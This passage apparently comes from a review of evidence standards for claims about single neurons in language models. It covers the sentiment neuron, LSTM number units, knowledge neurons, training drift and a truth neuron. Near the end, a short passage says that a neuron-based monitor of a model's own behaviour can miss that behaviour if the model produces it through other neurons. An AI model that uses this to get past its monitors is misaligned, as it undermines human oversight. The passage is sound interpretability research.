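A neuron on Mueller and colleagues' lists for two languages affects the verb in both, while a neuron on two of Kryvosheieva and colleagues' lists responds to errors in both languages, but they did not ablate the shared neurons. Neither result shows that a given activation has the same meaning in both languages. To test that, a researcher could run a French prompt with a singular subject and set the neuron to the activation it has on an English prompt with a plural subject. If the model then prefers the French plural verb, the neuron carries number in a form both languages use.

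### When training data produce separate groups

Armstrong and colleagues propose an explanation for why some properties have their own neurons and others don't. They also applied their activation-share score, described earlier for English, code, Spanish and Chinese, to four groups of academic subjects. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each category. In each model, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the MLP hidden units had a share above 60% for one language or for code. None of the 939,008 units in the three models had a share above 60% for an academic subject, even though a probe could identify the subject with over 85% accuracy.

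Their explanation is that separate groups of neurons form only where the training data already consist of parts with different tokens. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so training on one mostly doesn't change the other's neurons. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary, so training on them changes the same neurons.

This is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues never varied the training data. They also tested subjects and languages differently, using accuracy on multiple-choice questions for subjects and prediction error on long passages for languages. Removing the neurons with the highest share for a subject did have some subject-specific effect. It lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, compared with 3 to 8 points on the others. A better test would train several models on the same two languages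 and vary only how many tokens the languages share.

The neuron groups for different languages were almost completely separate, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.003. This is consistent with the evidence for shared agreement neurons, because the scoring method tends to produce separate groups. If a neuron is equally active in Spanish and Chinese, its share is split between them, so it is unlikely to rank near the top for either. The groups for academic subjects also hardly overlapped (at most 0.016), although Armstrong and colleagues do not consider those groups functional.

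### Later checkpoints

A neuron can also lose its role as training continues. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 Python constructs through 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. At each checkpoint, Wilam selected the 5% of MLP hidden units that responded most to each construct. For 16 constructs, the grammar largely determines a later token, such as the colon after a *for* statement, so Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted that token.

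These predictions mostly stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the model came to depend more on the selected neurons. At the first checkpoint, removing them raised the prediction error by 0.06 nats more than removing random neurons did. This difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. An increase of 0.40 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a third.

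The set of selected neurons kept changing for all 169 constructs. Only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end, compared with 5% expected by chance. Of the neurons that left a set between two checkpoints, 57% later returned, while 17% of similar neurons outside the set later entered it. Wilam suggests that each construct has a lasting pool of suitable neurons, and that the set at any checkpoint is a sample from it.

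Removing the old set of neurons from the final model raised the error by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42). Wilam reports that this effect cannot be distinguished from that of random neurons. The interval is too wide to show that the old neurons no longer matter, since it also includes 0.40, the effect of removing the current set. But in a direct comparison, the old set's effect was clearly weaker than the current set's.

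These results come from one training run of one code model, and the method could not have detected a gradual settling after about 500 billion tokens. They also concern groups of 7,373 neurons selected by how they responded. A few neurons selected for their effect on the output may be more stable. Wilam describes how Yao and co-workers followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia models. Accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the attention heads involved kept changing. The number of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, and most of those then stayed the same. But for factual knowledge, Wang and co-workers found that the top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between distant checkpoints of another model. Anyone who labels a neuron as a plural neuron should therefore state the checkpoint, and test the neuron again before using the label at a later checkpoint.

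### From a base model to a chat model

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model through further training. Le and Li tested whether the language neurons that CRANE had found in the base version of Llama 2 still mattered in its chat version. They removed the same MLP neurons without searching again, which lowered the multiple-choice scores by these amounts, in percentage points:

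| Neurons removed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Vietnamese | 2.9 | 2.2 | 12.0 |

The Vietnamese neurons seem to have kept their role. Removing them lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points, compared with 14.9 in the base model, and did less damage to English than before. Removing the English neurons lowered the English score by 3.1 points, down from 11.0, so they mostly lost their role. The Chinese neurons had almost no effect on the Chinese test, but even in the base model there was little evidence that they were Chinese neurons.

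All three interventions damaged the Vietnamese score most, and the same happened when a language model graded written answers. Vietnamese may be the easiest language to disrupt in this model. Le and Li do not report a random-neuron control for the chat model, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point drop is due to this fragility. In the base model, removing random neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by only about 1 point, so fragility probably does not explain the whole drop.

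### Separately trained models

Hidden unit 412 in layer 6 of one model has no special connection to unit 412 in layer 6 of another, even if the models share an architecture and training text. The two models start from different random weights, and reordering the hidden units within a block, along with their weights, would not change a model's output. Researchers therefore have to find a neuron's counterpart by comparing what the neurons do.

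To find a neuron's counterparts in other models, researchers can run the models on the same text and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Gurnee and co-workers studied such "universal neurons" in GPT-2 models in 2024. Wilam, Nandan and co-workers found in 2025 that over 80% of the universal neurons in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 small persisted between training steps 100,000 and 300,000. This percentage covers only neurons that already had counterparts, so it doesn't show how likely a given plural neuron is to have one. Neurons with matching activations could also have different effects on the verb, so researchers would still have to repeat the intervention in each model.

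A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models, just as a claim about English needs a sample of sentences. If a search finds a plural neuron in each of five separately trained models, the share of similar models that have one could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. Results vary more when the models have different architectures. For example, the ablations by Kryvosheieva and colleagues did far more damage in Gemma than in DeepSeek.

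## Judging whether the evidence is enough

The more strongly a claim about a neuron is worded, the more evidence it needs. Thousands of neurons may respond to plural subjects, but very few could be the main carrier of plurality. The table lists six common wordings and the minimum evidence needed to support each, using the subject's grammatical number as the example property. All the tests should use prompts that were not used to find the neuron.

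| Wording | Least evidence that supports it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Responds to the property" | The activation differs between singular and plural in minimal pairs, including nouns like *children* | The difference disappears for irregular plurals, or once word frequency is balanced |
| "Affects the output" | Moving the activation within its normal range changes the verb preference more than the same change to similar random neurons | The effect is no larger than for random neurons, or needs activations that no text produces |
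| "Carries part of the property's effect" | An interchange within minimal pairs moves the preference the expected way, by a stated share of the total effect | Interchanges in both directions do nothing, even with likely backup neurons removed |
| "Is specific to it" | The interchange also affects *have* and *themselves*, but not outputs that depend on gender or tense | It affects only *are*, or changes gender as much as number |
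| "Is the main carrier" | The neuron alone accounts for over half of the total effect in both directions, and no group without it does as well | Most of the effect survives the neuron's removal, or other neurons can produce it without this one |
| "Does so in general" | The same test succeeds in new constructions, natural text and every language or model that the claim covers | The effect disappears in one of those settings |

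A neuron that carries part of the effect must also respond to the property and affect the output. Whether a neuron is specific is separate from whether it is the main carrier, since one neuron could carry most of the information about both number and gender. Adding "in general" can strengthen any of the other wordings. The threshold of one half is a convention, so researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results.

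Three well-known claims from 2017 to 2021 show how to use the table. All three are about older models, and two are about a type of network that current chatbots no longer use.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. Its memory has 4,096 units, which are neither MLP hidden units nor residual-stream coordinates. The researchers ran the network on IMDB film reviews and used the units' final values to classify each review as positive or negative. A threshold on one unit correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The researchers concluded that this unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

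They also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote new reviews. At 1 the network wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote complaints. This is weak evidence that the unit affects the output. The paper prints samples without counting how many had the intended sentiment, some of the negative ones contain praise, and it doesn't compare the unit with others. The unit's value also rises and falls over a real review, so holding it constant probably puts the network in a state that ordinary text would not.

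Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the unit really held almost all the information. They removed it from the classifier's inputs, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy on four collections of reviews:

| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
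| All units | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the unit lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point on every dataset, so the other units contain nearly the same information. Using only the unit lowered performance by about 3 points on the datasets of short texts, but by less than 1 point on IMDB, the dataset behind the original claim.

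On the Stanford sentences, most of 1,000 classifiers trained on 100 random units each were more accurate than the sentiment unit. This comparison favours the random groups because their classifiers use 100 numbers instead of one. When Donnelly and Roegiest tested every unit individually, a few came close to the sentiment unit, but many were poor predictors. The sentiment unit is therefore unusual, but other units also predict sentiment.

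These experiments changed the classifier but not the network. They refute the claim about where the information is, but they don't show what the network would generate without the unit. Neither paper includes an interchange intervention, so we don't know how much of sentiment's effect on the output passes through the unit.

It is also safer to say that the sentiment unit responds to the sentiment of recent words than that it represents the sentiment of the review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford sentence, the classifier's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.3%. The classifier used all the units, so this is only indirect evidence about the sentiment unit, but it fits Radford and colleagues' description of a unit that tracks local sentiment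 as the text goes along.

The weaker claim has held up in other networks. Nvidia trained a copy of the model, as did Donnelly and Roegiest, and both groups found a similar unit with its sign reversed.

### Two number units in a recurrent network

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) made a narrower claim with better evidence. An LSTM is a recurrent network in which gates control what each unit stores, keeps and releases. Theirs had 1,300 units and was trained on Wikipedia. Using 600 sentences of each type, they set each unit to zero in turn and counted how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

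Two units stood out. Removing unit 776 damaged agreement only with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 damaged it only with singular ones:

| Test sentences | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys greet" | 100% | small drop | small drop |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | small drop |
| "The boys near the cars greet" | 99.0% | 78.3% | small drop |
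| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | small drop | 54.2% |
| Natural sentences | 93.9% | 75.3% | small drop |

A small drop here means less than 10%. No other unit consistently brought accuracy close to chance (50%) when the nearby noun differed in number from the subject.

The researchers also worked out why the units matter. Each one stores the subject's grammatical number, and its gates mostly block the next noun from overwriting it. Its outgoing weights favour verbs of one number over the other. A third unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and has strong connections to these gates. This explanation makes it much less likely that the ablation result is due only to the choice of replacement value.

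Zero is normally a questionable replacement value, but it may work well here. According to the follow-up study described below, each English unit is specialised for one grammatical number. If unit 776 stays near zero for singular subjects, setting it to zero gives it roughly its singular value, much as an interchange would. That would also explain why removing it hardly affects singular sentences.

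The term "main carrier" is justified only for sentences in which something separates the subject from the verb. Ten other units store the number of the most recent noun, which is enough for short sentences. Removing them lowered performance on the easier tests significantly more than removing random groups of ten did. The ablation tests covered only agreement, so they do not rule out other roles for units 776 and 988. De Cao and colleagues later searched the same English network, and their results suggested that unit 630 might be able to stand in for unit 988.

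Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, then tested how general the finding was by examining 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, removing two units on average, and never more than three, reduced accuracy to chance. In 19 of the networks, the most important unit stored number in the same way as in English, although in 7 of those a single unit handled both singular and plural. A few units also carried grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives must match.

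The most persuasive evidence is a successful prediction that, if so few units store number, the network should have trouble tracking two subjects at once, as in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The units should be occupied with *boy* until *knows*, leaving no reliable way to store the number of *farmer* until *watches*. The network did worse than chance on the inner verb here, while Italian speakers found such sentences hard but stayed above chance. A wrong account of the units would have been unlikely to predict the network's failure.

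By the table's standards, this is strong support for a claim about long-distance number agreement in this kind of LSTM, but weak evidence that GPT-2 or Llama has a plural neuron. An LSTM has to carry the subject's number from word to word in its units, whereas a transformer's attention blocks can retrieve it from the subject when predicting the verb. Radford and colleagues also suggest that LSTM gates, which act on each unit separately, may make single units more likely to develop their own meanings.

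### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed that a few MLP hidden units in BERT express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They used 27,738 facts, each worded in several ways with the answer masked. They scored every hidden unit at the masked position using integrated gradients, raising the unit's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. For each prompt, they selected the units with at least a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those selected for most wordings of the fact.

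This produced an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation changed the probability by only −1.47% and −1.27%.

The small number of neurons largely results from the method. For each relation, such as *capital*, the researchers adjusted the proportion of wordings that had to share a neuron until the average number of neurons was between two and five. A finding of about four neurons is therefore weak evidence of how many BERT uses.

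The suppression test is also partly circular. For one neuron, the integral of the gradient has a simple value:

> score = P(answer) with the normal activation − P(answer) with the activation at zero

The researchers chose neurons because setting them to zero lowered the probability of the answer, and then reported that setting them to zero lowered it. If they used the same prompts for both steps, as the paper's description suggests, some fall was almost guaranteed. The size of the fall is still informative. The result from doubling the neurons' activations is better evidence, because the score used to choose the neurons does not measure what happens above their normal activation.

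The comparison group was a weak control because its neurons responded to almost everything. Their average activation was 2.24 on random text and 2.47 on text about the fact. Randomly chosen neurons with similar variation in activation would have been a fairer comparison.

Tests on text from the web give separate evidence that the chosen neurons respond to facts. Their average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half. But the researchers masked the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, so the neurons may respond to any gap where a city's name belongs. In that case, "capital of Ireland" would be too narrow a label.

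A fall of 29% may also leave the answer unchanged. If BERT gives *Dublin* a probability of 0.60, suppressing the neurons would reduce it to about 0.43, which could easily still be the highest probability. It is fair to conclude that the neurons affect the output, but not that they store the fact.

### The reply, using grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammatical number. They used BLiMP sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the noun determines whether BERT should prefer *those* or *that*. They found one neuron for the singular words *this* and *that* (unit 2096 in layer 10) and another for the plural words *these* and *those* (unit 1094 in layer 9).

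Suppressing neurons like these mostly shifted the probabilities without changing which form BERT preferred. By the table's standards, these neurons affect the output, but the evidence counts against calling either one the main carrier. Because the neurons were chosen by their effect on particular words, it is also unclear whether unit 1094 carries plurality or just promotes *these* and *those*.

Niu and colleagues argue that MLP blocks store patterns of word use instead of knowledge. One of their reasons is that the search works as well for determiners as for capital cities. This is good evidence that a successful search does not identify knowledge in particular, but it doesn't count against the neurons' role in recalling facts, since a model could use the same kind of mechanism for grammar and geography.

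Their other tests set a stricter standard for editing a fact. If someone edits a model to name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country's capital is Rome. If an edit changes the model's answer about who treats a toothache, its answer about tooth pain should change to match. Existing editing methods did poorly on both tests. They had already done poorly on a test by Yao and co-workers of whether edited models could infer the consequences of a changed fact, with a success rate of about 50%, compared with 90% for simple rewordings.

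A model may store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case changing one would not change the other. A defender of knowledge neurons could make this reply, but the neurons would then contain something narrower than what people normally call knowing a fact.

### A truth neuron from 2026

A hidden unit in Llama 3 is a good test of the table among recent studies. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, interchanging the unit's activation removed 52.7% of the preference for the correct answer. This evidence is far stronger than the evidence for knowledge neurons, because the researchers took the new activation from a real statement and measured the result as a share of the whole effect.

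The evidence supports the claim that the unit carries part of the effect of truth on the answer. It barely passes the one-half threshold for a main carrier in the direction that removes the signal. Calling the unit the main carrier would also require evidence from the reverse interchange and evidence that no group without this unit carries as much of the effect.

The label "truth" needs a different kind of test because the unit might instead represent the answer the model is about to give, which normally matches the truth of the statement. Asking the model whether a statement is *false* would separate the two. For the same statement, this change of question should alter the activation of a neuron for answering "yes" but not that of a neuron for truth.

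A general claim about single neurons would be too strong, because a comparable effect in the other three models required a pair of hidden units. A reasonable conclusion is that one or two units can have a large effect on this task in models of this size.

The closest equivalent for grammatical number is Arora and colleagues' unit 4140 in Llama 3.1. The causal evidence covers only the group this unit belongs to, so for now the most anyone can claim is that the unit responds to plural nouns, and even that needs to be confirmed with minimal pairs.

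### Is one successful task enough?

Huang and colleagues hold that even one task that passes the interchange test is strong evidence for a neuron's label. Each task that fails should reduce confidence, although a researcher can never rule out that some untried task would pass.

The best argument for this standard is that the test is hard to pass by accident. In the task about years, each source prompt should produce a different answer, and few wrong explanations would predict all of those answers.

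The argument is much weaker for grammatical number, which has only two possible values, so a neuron that merely promotes *are* could pass every pair. An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose 1 in 100 candidate neurons really carries number, and 90% of those pass the test:

| Share of other candidates that pass | Chance that a neuron is genuine after one pass | After two passes |
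|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 45% |

The last column applies only if the tasks have independent weaknesses. Two tests of *is* against *are* with different nouns would share weaknesses, so the second task should use other words, such as *themselves* and *itself*.

### Should researchers have to rule out other explanations?

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their estimand and show that the evidence allows only one value for it. Their strongest argument is that some methods have worked in one setting and failed in another. Edits to a model have stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes have failed on new kinds of text.

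They argue that researchers can predict some of these failures by considering identifiability. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of paired reviews, a researcher can expect a method to mix the two, and can add pairs in which only the sentiment changes before relying on the result. Counting successful tasks would not reveal this problem if all the tasks share the same confounder.

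Stating an estimand takes only a paragraph, so there is little reason to leave it out. Proving identifiability is much harder. The theorems usually assume that a fixed set of true underlying variables produced the data, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has true labels for the concepts inside a language model. They propose asking instead what a researcher can distinguish with the available experiments. For a single neuron, this means listing the rival labels and running tests whose results would differ depending on which label is right, which is demanding but workable.

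### Judging a finding by its use

Supporters of pragmatic interpretability would judge a finding by what people can do with it. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and co-workers argued in 2025 that researchers should choose a measurable task that stands in for their real goal and count success on that task as progress.

There is a strong argument for judging a method by its success on a practical task. Such success is harder to dismiss than a high score for how well the method describes a model's internals, which is possible even when the model has random weights. For example, chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program, and it would be odd to discount that because nobody had proved the concepts were unique. Likewise, a threshold on the sentiment unit classifies IMDB reviews well even if the network also stores the information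 elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that this depends on what the method has found inside the model. The review classifier, for example, was about 92% accurate on ordinary test sentences, but one added word made it almost useless. Donnelly and Roegiest thought of adding a word because they suspected that the final values depended too much on the end of the text. A pragmatist can fairly answer that the test should have included sentences with an added word, but without some idea of what the units respond to, a researcher has little guidance on which practical tests to run.

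Both sides therefore need experiments on new kinds of input. They disagree about whether those experiments must support an explanation as well as a product, and the answer depends on what the product is for.

### What different uses require

| Use | Wording it depends on | Most important test |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | "Responds to the property" | Error rate on the text the monitor will meet, including attempts to fool it |
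| Steering | "Affects the output" | Size of the intended change and of any side effects |
| Editing | "Is the main carrier" and "is specific to it" | Behaviour on rewordings, related questions and unrelated text |
| Scientific explanation | Whichever wording the researcher publishes | Results on which rival explanations disagree |

For monitoring, the evidence is enough if the neuron works in practice. Someone who wants to flag angry reviews can use a neuron that has no effect on the model's output, as long as its activation reliably correlates with anger in incoming reviews. The main risk is that the reviews change, so the monitor needs regular checks against newly labelled reviews. Monitoring a model's own behaviour is harder, because the model may produce the same behaviour through other neurons while the monitored one stays inactive.

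Editing needs causal evidence because, as Huang and colleagues point out, changing a neuron that fails the intervention test will not change the model's behaviour. Passing the test is not enough if the model has other copies of the information. Deleting the sentiment unit, for instance, would leave plenty of information about sentiment in the network. Niu and colleagues also cite work by Hase and co-workers, who found that causal tracing, a method for locating where a model processes facts, was a poor guide to the effects of edits. An editor should therefore test the edited model directly, however good the evidence about the neuron.

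Joshi and colleagues also accept that some uses need less precise identification than others. If a method returns only mixtures of number and topic, a linear classifier may still read the subject's number from them, even though changing any one mixture would also change the topic. To steer number safely, a researcher needs to know which set of quantities belongs to number and not to topic. For editing, Joshi and colleagues ask that each quantity be identified separately.

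A scientific explanation can't be judged by whether it works for a practical task, so its wording has to match the evidence exactly. The claim "Unit 412 is GPT-2's plural neuron" would need the evidence in every row of the first table. A researcher with one good set of interchanges could write that unit 412 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small carries 20% of the effect of the subject's number on the choice between *is* and *are*, in sentences with a prepositional phrase. Other researchers could check that claim quickly, and it would remain true even if someone later found a second neuron with the same effect.
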